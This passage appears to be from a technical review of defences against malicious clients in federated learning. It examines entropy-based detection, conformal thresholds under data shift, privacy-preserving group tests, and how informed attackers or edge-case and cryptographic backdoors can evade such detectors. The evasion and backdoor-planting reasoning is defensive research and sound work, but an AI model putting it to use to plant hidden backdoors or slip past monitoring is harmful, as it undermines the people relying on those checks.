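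In Alharbi and colleagues' SD-CSFL, the server excludes a flagged client's update and also withholds the new global model from that client in the next round. The client continues to train its old local model, and the server continues to score it. If a later score falls between the thresholds, the server includes the client's model in the average again and sends the client the current global model.

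Withholding the latest model from a flagged client makes it harder for an attacker to adapt to that model, but it can also cause an honest client to be flagged repeatedly. A client with only images of cats and trucks may get a low score, and so be flagged, because its model is very confident. If it then keeps training on the same images without the other clients' contributions, its model will probably become more confident and its score will fall further. The false-positive limit no longer holds for this client, because clients that train from an old model aren't exchangeable with those that have the new one.

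By contrast, extra training could bring a client flagged for a high score into the accepted band by lowering its entropy. The server would then average in a model that the client trained from an outdated starting point, and the benefit of a common start would be lost.

At δ = 0.60, the published rule withholds the model from 18 of the 30 clients after every round, so most clients would soon have old models. Alharbi and colleagues don't report how long honest clients stay excluded or whether their scores drift. Either could matter more to a hospital than the false-positive rate for a single round.

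Their alternative is to send flagged clients the global model with noise of scale 0.0001 added. This is meant to keep attackers from learning that they have been flagged and to let honest clients keep up. Weights in a small network are often between 0.01 and 0.1 in size, so an honest client loses almost nothing, and the trap described above largely disappears. But an attacker gets a nearly perfect copy of the model. Two colluding attackers could also compare their copies and notice any difference.

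A simpler policy is to leave flagged updates out of the average but send every client the same global model. An honest client that is wrongly flagged then loses only that round's contribution and starts the next round with the same model as everyone else. Withholding the model harms an honest client much more, so the operator can reserve it for clients with a long record of flags or a failed audit.

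### Secure aggregation and group tests

Scoring clients separately conflicts with secure aggregation, a common privacy measure that uses cryptography to show the server only the sum of the updates. For example, each pair of clients can agree on random numbers that one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise, but the random numbers cancel in the sum. The server therefore can't run any single client's model to compute its entropy score.

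Some methods compute on encrypted updates instead. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes one called PEAR, which computes similarity measures under encryption and uses them to weight the updates. An entropy score would be much harder to compute this way, because the server would have to run an encrypted neural network on thousands of images.

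*FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) adapts a method from medical screening, where laboratories pool samples to run fewer tests. The server puts clients into overlapping groups and sees only the sum of each group's models. It tests each sum for signs of an attack and uses the pattern of results to work out which clients are probably malicious. It then removes those clients and securely aggregates the remaining clients' models.

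In one of their examples, clients 1, 2 and 4 form one group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form another. If only the first group tests positive and the tests are reliable, client 2 is innocent and the attacker is client 1, client 4 or both. If both groups test positive, client 2 could be the only attacker, or each group could contain a different attacker. Testing more groups would narrow down the possibilities. Since real tests are sometimes wrong, the server uses methods developed for error-correcting codes to infer the most likely set of attackers.

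If each group contains one client, the server sees every client's model, and if one group contains all the clients, the scheme is ordinary secure aggregation. Otherwise, privacy depends on how the groups overlap as well as on their size, because the server can subtract one group's sum from another's. For example, if one group contains clients 1, 3 and 4 and another contains clients 1, 4 and 5, subtracting the sums leaves the difference between the models of clients 3 and 5. Both groups have three members, but Xhemrishi and colleagues prove that the protection is only as good as secure aggregation among the smallest number of clients that such a combination can isolate, which is two in this example.

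Larger groups also make it harder to find attackers. With five attackers among 15 clients, a random group of three contains none of them 26% of the time, and a random group of six only 4%. FedGT needs some negative results to clear anyone, so if every group tests positive, it flags all the clients.

Group tests would also make a conformal threshold harder to set. To test sums of three models, the server needs reference scores from honest groups of three. Twenty-four trusted clients form only eight non-overlapping groups, so the smallest possible p-value rises from 1/25 to 1/9. Averaging an attacker's model with two honest ones may also weaken its effect on the score.

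Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejó (2025), in *Detect & Score*, repeat the group tests in nearly every round, with different groups each time, and add up the evidence. They also adapt Quality Inference, an earlier method that rewards or penalises clients according to how much their group improves the model compared with other groups. The table gives F1 scores when five of the 15 clients attack by shifting all their training labels by one class. ISIC2019 contains skin-lesion images, and the non-IID CIFAR-10 data have a = 0.5. The last column gives results for a comparison method that looks at each client's model separately and so provides no privacy.

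| Data | FedGT, one round | FedGT, all rounds | Quality Inference, one round | Quality Inference, all rounds | Individual models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, IID | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, non-IID | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| ISIC2019 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Combining rounds helped FedGT greatly on IID data but hardly at all on the non-IID version of CIFAR-10. This is probably because extra rounds average out random errors, but an honest client with unusual data looks unusual every time. Fisher's method fails for the same reason. Reusing the same groups in every round brought no improvement either. Quality Inference did much better on non-IID data, though its results there varied a lot between runs. With a single attacker on non-IID CIFAR-10, Quality Inference's F1 fell to 0.72 and FedGT's to 0.42. In both methods, the server separates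 attackers from honest clients by clustering their scores, so neither limits the rate of false alarms.

Repeated testing also weakens privacy. Late in training, a client's model barely changes between rounds, so the server can combine sums from different rounds almost as if they came from the same round. With eight groups per round, two rounds would give the server 16 equations for 15 nearly constant models, which could be enough to recover each client's model approximately. Xhemrishi and colleagues leave open how to design groups that prevent this.

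## What the guarantee covers when data shift

A conformal test limits false alarms only while a new honest client's score is exchangeable with the reference scores. This condition can hold even when data differ across clients, but most false alarms may then fall on a minority of honest clients. The limit can fail if honest scores change after the server collects its references, or if new clients differ systematically from the reference clients.

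### Which shifts matter

When the references and the new clients are drawn at random from the same population, a 5% false-positive rate is an average over that population, so some clients may have a much higher rate.

Scores also change during training because entropy usually falls as models become more confident. Suppose honest scores averaged 0.60 when the server collected its references and now average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05 both times. A one-sided test at the 5% level still uses its old threshold of about 0.68, so it flags almost no honest clients but also accepts an attacker who scores 0.50. A two-sided test also rejects scores below about 0.50, so it flags almost every honest client.

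New clients may also differ from the reference clients from the start. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, Barber, Candès, Ramdas and Tibshirani used data from 1,119 counties in the Eastern time zone to predict the change in Democratic votes in 1,957 counties elsewhere in the 2020 US presidential election. Standard conformal intervals with a 90% target contained the true value only 74.3% of the time. The guarantee could fail in the same way if a server takes its references from large teaching hospitals and then tests rural clinics.

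The limit on false alarms still holds when the calibration images differ from the clients' data, as long as the difference affects all honest clients in the same way. This would be the case if every honest model learned from photographs of cats and the server scored them all on paintings.

Even a harmless mismatch can weaken detection. Suppose honest scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and an attack raises a model's score by 0.20 on average. A test with a 5% false-positive rate and many reference scores catches about 99% of these attackers. If unfamiliar images raise the honest mean to 0.90 and the standard deviation of both honest and attackers' scores to 0.30, the test still has a 5% false-positive rate but catches only 16% of attackers.

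### How far the false-positive rate can rise

Let P be the distribution of honest scores when the server collects its references, and let Q be the distribution of scores from new honest clients. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest possible difference between an event's probability under P and under Q. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

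Suppose the new client's score is independent of the reference scores, and the references give a threshold t. The event "score above t" has some probability under P, and its probability under Q is at most TV(P, Q) higher. This is true for every t, so it is also true on average over the possible reference sets. The conformal guarantee limits the average under P to α, and therefore

false-positive rate ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

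The next table applies this to a 5% test with many references. Honest scores originally follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and only the mean changes.

| Change in mean score | TV(P, Q) | Limit on false-positive rate | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.01 | 0.08 | 13% | 7% |
| +0.05 | 0.38 | 43% | 26% |
| +0.15 | 0.87 | 92% | 91% |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 92% | practically 0% |

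The bound is almost exact for the large increase but far too pessimistic for the decrease, because total variation ignores the direction of a shift. Xu, Xie and Chen (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, make the related criticism that total variation doesn't capture how the effect of a shift varies with α. They instead use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move and is 0.15 for the two larger shifts in the table. Their method brought coverage to within 3.2 percentage points of its target on six datasets, but it works partly by changing how the model learns to represent its inputs. In federated learning the clients do that training, and some of them may be malicious.

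For the guarantee, only the distance between the distributions of scores matters. Two groups of hospitals could hold completely different images, with a total variation distance of 1, and still produce models with the same distribution of average entropy. Barber and colleagues stress this advantage, since a single-number score leaves out most of the ways data can differ.

But a server can rarely measure even the distance between scores, because it would need a large sample of new clients that it knows to be honest. By a standard inequality, estimating one cumulative distribution to within five percentage points everywhere, with 95% confidence, can take about 740 independent scores. With 30 clients, the bound is mainly useful for working out how much shift a test could tolerate.

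### A minority of unusual honest clients

Suppose honest clients' scores have a mean of 0.30 for 90% of clients and 0.45 for the other 10%. Scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The minority might be clinics that hold images of only a few diseases, which makes their models less certain about other diseases.

If the references are a large random sample of all honest clients, the 5% threshold is about 0.45, which is roughly the minority's mean. If the references come from the majority alone, the threshold is 0.38.

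| Source of the threshold | Majority flagged | Minority flagged | All honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All honest clients (0.45) | 0.1% | 49% | 5% |
| Majority only (0.38) | 5% | 91% | 14% |
| Each group separately (0.38 and 0.53) | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the first row, the test meets its guarantee but rejects almost half of the minority clients and very few others. An operator who monitored only the overall rate would miss this disparity. In the second row, the guarantee covers the majority but not the whole population, because the references leave out one client in ten.

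The first threshold also lets attackers in the majority group score higher without being detected. It lies three standard deviations above that group's mean, so an attacker there with a score of 0.44 passes. The threshold for the majority alone would reject this attacker.

### Separate thresholds for groups

The most direct remedy is to rank each client only against references from its own group. This is Mondrian conformal prediction, which Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer describe in their 2005 book. It requires exchangeability within each group but allows any difference between groups. In the example, each group then loses 5% of its honest clients (third row of the table).

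Each group then needs at least 19 references of its own for a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the trusted clients are a random sample of the honest population, the server needs about 190 of them to expect 19 from the minority. A federation the size of the SD-CSFL experiments would have only about three minority clients, and with three references the smallest possible p-value is 1/4.

The server also has to define the groups without looking at the scores it is about to test. Otherwise it could put every high-scoring client into a group of its own and flag no one. The server can use contracts and registration records to tell whether a client is a clinic or a teaching hospital, but it usually can't see which diseases appear in the client's data. If clients choose their own groups, an attacker can join the one with the most lenient threshold. Even an attacker that really belongs to the minority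 can score higher without being flagged under the 0.53 threshold than under either of the other rules in the table.

Dividing the clients into smaller groups doesn't guarantee coverage for each client. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) explains that no conformal method can generally guarantee coverage for every exact input value. A clinic with a very rare mix of diseases may still face a false-positive rate well above 5% within its group.

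### Weighting by known differences

Sometimes the server has references from every group but in the wrong proportions. If it knows the correct proportions, it can weight the references to compensate. Each client gets a weight w equal to its group's share among new honest clients divided by its group's share among references. The weighted p-value is

p = (weight of the new client + weights of references with scores at least as large) / (weight of the new client + weights of all references)

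Suppose 98 of 100 references come from the majority and two from the minority, although the minority makes up 10% of new honest clients. Each majority reference then has a weight of 0.90/0.98, or about 0.92, and each minority reference has a weight of 0.10/0.02, or 5. Together, the two minority references count for 10% of the total reference weight, which matches the minority's share of new honest clients.

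Barber and colleagues trace this approach to 2019 work by Tibshirani and others on covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. The equivalent assumption here is that the mix of groups may change but the distribution of honest scores within each group does not. The weights, known as density ratios or likelihood ratios, must also be accurate. If the references include no minority clients, the required weight is infinite and reweighting cannot help.

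Weighting does less than separate thresholds because it corrects only the overall rate at which the test flags honest clients. With enough references, it would move the threshold from about 0.39 to 0.45, where the test flags 5% of all honest clients but 49% of the minority. With only two minority references, weighting would also be unreliable. A new minority client adds its own weight of 5, so its smallest possible p-value is 5/105, or 4.8%, and the test can flag it only if it scores above every reference.

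*Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* weights the shared calibration information separately for each participant, with the aim of making the prediction sets valid for each one. A detector could similarly give more weight to references that resemble the client it is testing, but this would require information about each client's data.

Label-shift corrections assume instead that class proportions change while the images within each class look the same. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* applies such a correction to prediction sets. A server could adapt the idea to client scores by averaging a model's entropy across classes, weighting each class by its share of that client's data instead of weighting all classes equally.

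The correction would remove the disadvantage that clients with few classes have on a balanced calibration set. In the earlier example, the client with eight classes scored 0.40 and the client with two scored 1.00. With weights that match each client's own data, both would score 0.20, the entropy on the classes in their data.

Scoring each model according to its client's class proportions could make honest clients' scores much more alike, but it depends on clients reporting those proportions truthfully. An attacker could claim to hold only the classes on which its model looks most ordinary. The server would also no longer check a model on classes that its client claims to lack, even though an attacker's update could damage the global model's performance on those classes.

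### Recent references and gradual drift

Changes during training are easier to handle. If enough trusted clients start from the current global model in every round, the server can rank new scores against theirs without using older ones. If a round has too few trusted clients, the server has to use older scores, preferably with less weight.

Barber and colleagues work out how much this can cost. The server gives reference i a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, gives the new client a weight of 1, and calculates the same weighted p-value as before. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores and Sⁱ the same list after the new score and reference i swap places. In terms of false alarms, their theorem is

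false-positive rate ≤ α + Σᵢ w̃ᵢ · TV(S, Sⁱ)

where w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the reference weights.

The proof compares the real list of scores with one in which the new score has swapped places with the score at a random position, drawn with probability proportional to its weight. In any list, the scores extreme enough to be flagged carry at most a fraction α of the total weight, so the drawn position holds one of them with probability at most α. The total variation terms limit how much the swap can change this probability.

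If the scores are exchangeable, swapping two of them does not change their joint distribution, so every distance is zero and the usual guarantee holds for any fixed weights. If they are independent, with reference i drawn from Pᵢ and the new score from Q, each distance is at most 2TV(Pᵢ, Q). The limit on the increase can therefore be almost twice the one from the direct argument above, but the theorem also covers references that all come from different distributions.

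Suppose ten trusted clients take part in each round, different ones each time, and the distribution of honest scores shifts by at most 0.01 in total variation distance per round. Ten reference scores are too few for a 5% test, so the server also uses the ten from the previous round at full weight. This raises the false-positive rate by at most 2 × 10 × 0.01/21, or about one percentage point.

The server could instead use all earlier rounds, halving the weights for each round further back. After many rounds, the total reference weight is again about 20, but the limit on the increase is 1.9 points. For a given total weight, this limit is always smallest when the most recent references get full weight and the others get none. But gradually declining weights spread the total over more clients, which makes the threshold steadier. By the formula Barber and colleagues use, the effective sample size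 is 31 scores with halving, compared with 21 for the two-round rule.

At the 5% level, the reference weights must add up to at least 19, or the test can never flag any client. If the references arrive one at a time and each one's weight is a fixed fraction of the next one's, that fraction must be at least 0.95.

A sudden change, such as the server changing the learning rate or a new group of hospitals joining, takes longer to overcome. If each weight is 0.99 times the next, the false-positive rate can rise by up to 0.99ᵏ, where k is the number of references collected since the change. This limit falls below five percentage points after about 300 new references, or about 60 if the factor is 0.95.

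In simulations with a 90% coverage target, ordinary conformal intervals missed the true value 16.5% of the time when the data changed abruptly and 16.2% when they drifted. A weighting factor of 0.99 reduced the miss rates to 11.6% and 11.2%, close to the intended 10%, but made the intervals about 15% wider. On Australian electricity data, the same weights reduced the miss rate from 14.8% to 11.0%. In detecting malicious updates, wider intervals correspond to higher thresholds, so a server that uses weights to prevent false alarms will probably miss more attackers.

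The theorem still applies when the same trusted clients return in every round, but its bound is too large to be useful. If 20 clients keep the same scores for five rounds, swapping one of those 100 scores with a new client's score breaks up a set of five identical values. This makes S and Sⁱ easy to tell apart, so their total variation distance is close to 1.

### Comparing clients with their own past

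Some federated conformal methods, such as Lari and colleagues' work on prediction intervals, assume only partial exchangeability, in which each client's new examples are exchangeable with that client's own earlier ones but not with other clients' examples. A server could apply this assumption to client scores by ranking each client's latest score against its scores from earlier rounds.

An honest client that is unusual but consistent would then look normal, even if the server knew nothing about its data. At the 5% level, the test would need at least 19 earlier rounds per client and scores with no trend. Since entropy usually falls during training, the server might first subtract the median score of trusted clients in each round.

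Such a test could catch a client that begins to attack after a long honest period, but not one that attacks in the same way from the first round, because that client's own history would make the attack look normal.

### Adjusting the test after errors

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects for drift by using feedback. After an error, the method makes the test more lenient, and after a correct decision it makes the test slightly stricter. For tests of honest clients, the rule is

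new level = old level + γ × (target rate − error)

where the error is 1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of each step. With a 5% target and γ = 0.01, a false flag lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points, and it takes 19 honest clients passing the test to restore it. The long-run error rate therefore stays near 5%, even if the scores drift in an unpredictable way.

The method adjusts its level using past errors, but a server usually never learns whether a flagged client was honest. If the server counts every flag as an error, the method will eventually flag about 5% of all clients, whatever their scores. With 40% attackers, it could then catch at most one attacker in eight. If the server never counts a flag as an error, the level keeps rising until the test flags every client.

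Audits could provide real feedback, but they would be slow and cost money. The server could also measure errors on clients it already trusts. But if it has enough trusted clients in each round to do this well, it can use their scores as references and get a guarantee for every round, instead of one that holds only on average over many rounds.

### Building in a margin for shift

If the operator can't correct a shift but can bound its size, the server can choose a threshold that allows for the worst case. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) covers two kinds of change at once. Every score can move by up to a distance d, and the scores of a share r of the population can take any value.

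For a client test, the server can set the conformal threshold at level α − r and then add d to it. Apart from the share r, a new honest client can exceed the higher threshold only if its score would have exceeded the original threshold before the shift. This has probability at most α − r, so the total false-positive rate is at most α.

With α = 0.05, r = 0.03 and d = 0.02, the server would set the threshold for a 2% test and then add 0.02. If honest scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold rises from 0.38 to 0.42. The 2% test also raises the minimum number of references from 19 to 49. Aolaritei and colleagues' corollary for their own version is slightly more cautious and would require 99 references.

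The method can't produce a useful threshold if r is at least α, because the clients whose scores can take any value could then account for the entire allowed error rate. In the minority example, a server with references only from the majority would need r to be about 0.09 if it set d to zero, which is too large for a 5% test. But the minority's scores are the majority's scores plus 0.15, so d = 0.15 and r = 0 would also cover the shift. The threshold would then rise to 0.53 for everyone, including attackers in the majority, whose threshold would be 0.38 if each group had its own.

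Aolaritei and colleagues tested their robust prediction sets on images with added noise and up to 5% of labels altered. The robust sets met their 90% coverage target, while ordinary conformal sets fell below it. In iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife photographs in 182 classes, the data shifted naturally because camera locations and recording dates changed. With the best settings, the robust sets reached 90% coverage there and contained about seven classes each.

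These results show that a margin can work, but choosing its size is still difficult. In the image experiments, a margin derived strictly from the theory was too loose, so the researchers used a smaller one that worked in practice. For iWildCam, they compared many settings on the test data and left automatic selection to future work. To make the same comparison, a server would need scores from new clients known to be honest.

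Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average over possible reference sets, as *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) notes. Other recent work does not address distribution shift. For example, Dubey and colleagues protect prediction sets against arbitrary reports from malicious participants, but their guarantee does not cover unmodelled shift.

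### Does recalculating the thresholds handle drift?

Alharbi and colleagues claim that SD-CSFL is resilient to client drift and non-IID data because it recalculates its percentile thresholds in every round. This is partly right, because any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the decisions unchanged. For example, if training halves every client's entropy, the thresholds halve too, and the server flags the same clients. A fixed threshold, such as Sageflow's, doesn't adapt to such changes.

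Recalculation doesn't help with lasting differences between honest clients, because those differences affect the order of the scores. In the minority example with no attackers, the 70th percentile of the scores is about 0.34. At δ = 0.60, the published rule would therefore flag about 99% of minority clients in every round. A 5% conformal test whose references represent all honest clients would flag 49% of them.

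The result also depends on which other clients are in the round. If 12 of 30 clients are high-scoring attackers, they fill the upper tail of the scores, so the rule usually keeps the minority clients and rejects only low-scoring honest ones. The rule could therefore accept an honest hospital's updates during an attack and reject them once the attack ends, even if the hospital's data have not changed.

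The published experiments compare two levels of unevenness, but they don't test drift directly, because clients' data don't change and no new kinds of clients join during training. The reported false-positive rates are similar at both levels, but the published rule can't produce those rates, so they don't show that recalculation keeps false positives stable.

Finally, recalculation can hide a change that the operator should investigate. If the average entropy jumped from 0.4 to 1.5 between two rounds, something would probably be wrong with the global model or the calibration images, but the rule would still flag 18 of the 30 clients. Recording the median score in each round would reveal the jump with almost no extra work.

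## Attackers who know the detector

None of the attacks in the SD-CSFL experiments was designed with the entropy score in mind. An attacker who knows about the score can try to return a harmful model that scores like an honest client's. The conformal guarantee does not protect against this because it covers only honest clients.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

Let P be the distribution of honest clients' scores and M the distribution of attackers' scores. Whatever range of scores the server flags, an attacker's chance of falling in it is at most TV(P, M) higher than an honest client's, by the definition of total variation distance. If the new client's score is independent of the references, this also holds on average over the possible reference sets. A test with a false-positive rate of at most α therefore satisfies

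detection rate ≤ α + TV(P, M)

The limit applies to any rule that uses only the score, including one-sided and two-sided tests. The table gives values for a 5% test. The third column assumes that both groups' scores are normal with the same standard deviation and that attackers score higher on average. The last column assumes that 40% of clients are malicious before filtering.

| TV(P, M) | Highest possible detection rate | Detection rate with normal scores | Lowest possible share of attackers after filtering |
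|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| 0.3 | 35% | 19% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 95% | 3% |

At a distance of zero, the server flags attackers as often as honest clients, so filtering doesn't change the proportion of attackers. This can happen even with a very harmful model, such as an honest model with its outputs reordered.

A large distance doesn't guarantee detection, because the formula gives only an upper limit. If every attacker scores exactly at the honest median, the distance is 1, since continuous honest scores almost never take that value. But a test that flags extreme scores will miss practically all of these attackers. An attacker is therefore even safer aiming for the middle of the accepted band than imitating the whole honest distribution.

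Testing over many rounds can increase the maximum detection rate. Suppose attackers score 0.2 standard deviations above honest clients on average, and all scores are normal and independent. The total variation distance between the two score distributions is 0.08, so a test of one round with a 5% false positive rate catches at most 13% of attackers. Testing each client's average over 100 rounds at the same false positive rate catches about 64%. The real gain would be smaller, because honest clients also have lasting differences that averaging doesn't remove.

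### Why one number leaves so much freedom

The small network in the CIFAR-10 experiments has about 620,000 parameters, assuming the usual 3 × 3 filters and an image that halves in width and height after each convolutional layer. Holding the average entropy at a fixed value imposes one equation on these parameters, so for small changes to the model it rules out roughly one direction out of 620,000. Because the server accepts a range of scores, it still allows some changes in that direction.

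Most of these directions are useless to an attacker, who still has to do some damage. The score works only if damaging updates also tend to produce unusual entropy. Li and colleagues assume a similar link for their confidence score, arguing that every type of attack makes a model less certain. That may hold for attackers who ignore the score, but an attacker who knows it can also train the model to keep the score normal. Backdoor attacks already use this approach to keep a model's distance from the global model normal.

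Adding more scores doesn't necessarily help, since ten scores rule out only about ten directions. A score that directly measures harm is better. If a model is accurate on a large, secret and representative set of labelled images, it is probably accurate on similar images too, whatever the attacker knows. This test protects against attacks on accuracy, but not against a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the images.

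Secrecy does less to protect the entropy score. A model's average entropy over thousands of images will be close to its average over another large set of the same kind, so an attacker can estimate the score without the server's images. Alharbi and colleagues have also published their code and synthetic datasets. The thresholds depend on other clients' scores, but an attacker can roughly estimate those scores by training a model honestly.

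SD-CSFL withholds the next global model from flagged clients, so attackers can also learn whether it accepted their updates. Over 100 rounds, twelve attackers would see 1,200 of these decisions, which could help them work out where the accepted band lies. Sending every client the same global model removes this signal.

### What the attackers in the experiments know

Alharbi and colleagues assume that attackers act independently and can't see honest updates, but some of the original attacks rely on more information or coordination than these assumptions allow.

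| Attack | What the original attackers use | Conflict with SD-CSFL's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Inner product manipulation | The average honest update | Requires knowledge of honest updates |
| "A Little Is Enough" | Shared estimates from the attackers' own data | Requires coordination |
| CerP | A jointly tuned trigger | Requires coordination |
| A3FL | The global model and the attackers' own data | None |
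| F3BA | The global model and the attackers' own data | None |

The paper is inconsistent about what attackers have access to. According to the appendix, attackers using "A Little Is Enough" estimate the mean and standard deviation from honest clients, but under the main paper's threat model, they have no access to those clients' updates.

For inner product manipulation, Alharbi and colleagues give a formula that needs only the attacker's own gradient g and the model's weights w:

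malicious update = ε · sign(g ⊙ w)

Here ε is the strength of the attack, not the share of attackers, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Each entry of the update has the same sign as the gradient where the weight is positive and the opposite sign where it is negative. Networks usually have many weights of each sign, so the terms of the update's inner product with the gradient largely cancel. The update therefore neither follows nor reverses the gradient, and an attack that uses this formula may be much weaker than the original.

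Assuming that attackers act independently is reasonable in some federations but not in others. Thirty hospitals may have little opportunity to conspire, but one person can control many phones or fake accounts. Attackers can also learn something about honest updates without seeing them individually, because anyone who receives two consecutive global models can subtract the first from the second to get the average accepted update.

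Alharbi and colleagues call their five attacks adaptive, but these attacks adapt to the global model or to older defences, not to SD-CSFL.

### Backdoors in rare images

A backdoor doesn't need an artificial trigger. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which make a model misclassify real but rare inputs. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes, so ordinary test images don't reveal the backdoor. A server that generates aeroplane pictures from text prompts would probably miss it too, unless the prompts mentioned that airline.

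Earlier research found that limiting the size of updates and adding a little noise largely stopped backdoors that work by replacing the global model. Wang and colleagues showed that edge-case backdoors could get past these measures. They tested five defences, including Krum and a geometric median, with an attacker taking part in one round in ten. Attackers who could choose the model they sent and carefully limited its distance from the global model got past all five. Attackers who could change only their training data usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10, but succeeded against update clipping and the geometric median.

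The attack became weaker when honest clients also had correctly labelled Southwest images, but it was still fairly effective when those clients held half of the images. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their attacks defeat every defence, and they didn't test an entropy score.

They also prove three theoretical results. The most relevant one connects backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to fool a model. Suppose small changes of size at most *e* can make a network give the attacker's chosen answers on a set of m rare images. Then there is a change to one layer's weights that produces those answers on the unaltered images and leaves the outputs on a given set of clean images exactly the same. The size of the weight change is at most

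*e*√m / ρ

where ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's inputs, with one row for each clean or rare image.

If the clean set includes the calibration images, the altered model has exactly the same entropy score as the original. But the theorem covers only fully connected networks and requires the rows of the matrix to be linearly independent, so the layer needs at least as many inputs as there are images. Under the assumptions above, the widest fully connected layer in SD-CSFL's CIFAR-10 network has 2,048 inputs, while the calibration set has 14,523 images. The theorem therefore can't guarantee an exact match on all of them, though a close match might still be possible.

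The weight change may also be large. With *e* = 0.1, 25 rare images and ρ = 1, the limit is 0.5, and the theorem assumes that every layer's weight matrix has a norm of at most 1. A server that restricts the size of updates might reject such a change.

Checking a network for backdoors is also NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. But Wang and colleagues define the task as deciding whether the network agrees with the correct labelling on every possible input, so even an ordinary mistake counts as a backdoor. And NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that typical backdoors are hard to find.

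The third result is that a backdoor can occupy so little of the input space that gradient-based searches will almost certainly miss it. The proof sketch in the main text uses inputs whose average coordinate is at least 1/2, but half of all uniformly distributed inputs meet this condition. Raising the cut-off to 3/4 repairs the example, because the share of uniform inputs that meet it is then at most e⁻³⁸⁴ for inputs with 3,072 coordinates, as in a CIFAR-10 image.

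### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result using digital signatures. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but anyone can check with a public key. The method treats one part of each input as a message and another as its signature. It adds to the model a checker that changes its answer only when the signature is valid.

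The attacker can slightly alter any input to contain a valid signature. A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. If one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can find any input on which the original and backdoored models differ. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them.

If the original model is honest, its backdoored version will almost certainly give the same outputs on any calibration images the server uses. Their entropy scores will then also be the same, so the distance between the honest and malicious score distributions is practically zero. This is true of any score computed from outputs on images that the server can generate or collect without the key.

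The result doesn't transfer completely to federated learning. Goldwasser and colleagues study a customer who hires a company to train a whole model, whereas a federated client contributes one model to an average. The server can inspect the client's weights, and the signature method isn't designed to hide the checker from that inspection. The client also has to fit the checker into an architecture that the server chose, and averaging with 29 other models could easily break the checker.

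Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors can survive further training. They can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that gradient descent doesn't change it, whatever the loss. They do this by making the network robust to a change in any single weight. Federated averaging changes nearly all the weights at once, so this result doesn't show that the backdoor would survive averaging.

They also construct backdoors that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. These backdoors apply to certain networks with one hidden layer and random features, and rely on the assumption that other mathematical problems are hard. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that set the features. In federated learning, the server sends every client its starting weights, so a client cannot choose those features.

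Some defences don't require the server to detect the backdoor. One is to make many copies of an input, add different random noise to each, and average the model's predictions. This can neutralise a trigger that changes the input much less than the noise does. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design a larger trigger.

Clients could also prove cryptographically that they ran the agreed training algorithm. This takes considerably more computation than training alone. Data poisoning would still be possible, because a client can run the correct algorithm on images with false labels.

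### How honest differences limit any filter

An attacker can also exploit the server's uncertainty about which unusual clients are honest. Suppose each update is a single number, and 12 of 30 clients send 1 while the other 18 send 0. If the 12 are malicious, the honest average is 0. But the 12 could be honest clients with unusual data, and if 12 of the clients that sent 0 are malicious instead, the honest average is 12/18, or about 0.67.

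The server receives the same 30 numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. Whatever rule it uses, that answer is at least 0.33 away from the honest average in one of the cases. With six clients sending 1 and up to six attackers, the same argument gives a minimum error of 0.125.

More generally, let ε be the share of attackers and σ the largest standard deviation that honest updates may have. No rule can guarantee an error below

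(σ/2) · √(ε / (1 − 2ε))

when fewer than half of the clients are malicious. This is 0.29σ with 20% attackers and 0.71σ with 40%, and it grows without limit as their share approaches half. If honest clients all send the same update, σ is zero and so is the minimum error. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, and also Allouah and colleagues, have proved lower bounds of this kind for training with malicious participants.

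The argument assumes that the server has only the updates. Trusted clients can help if they represent the whole honest population, because their updates show whether honest clients ever send 1. Labelled images can also help by showing which updates improve the model, but only if they include the kinds of data that unusual honest clients hold.

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (2025) also treats differences between clients as an opportunity for attackers. In its method, FoundationFL, the server adds synthetic updates in each round and then applies an established rule, such as the median or a trimmed mean. If the server added 30 honest-looking updates to a round with 12 attackers among 30 clients, the attackers' share would fall from 40% to 20%. Depending on their content, however, the added updates could also outweigh those from honest clients with rare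 data.

### How to test a detector fairly

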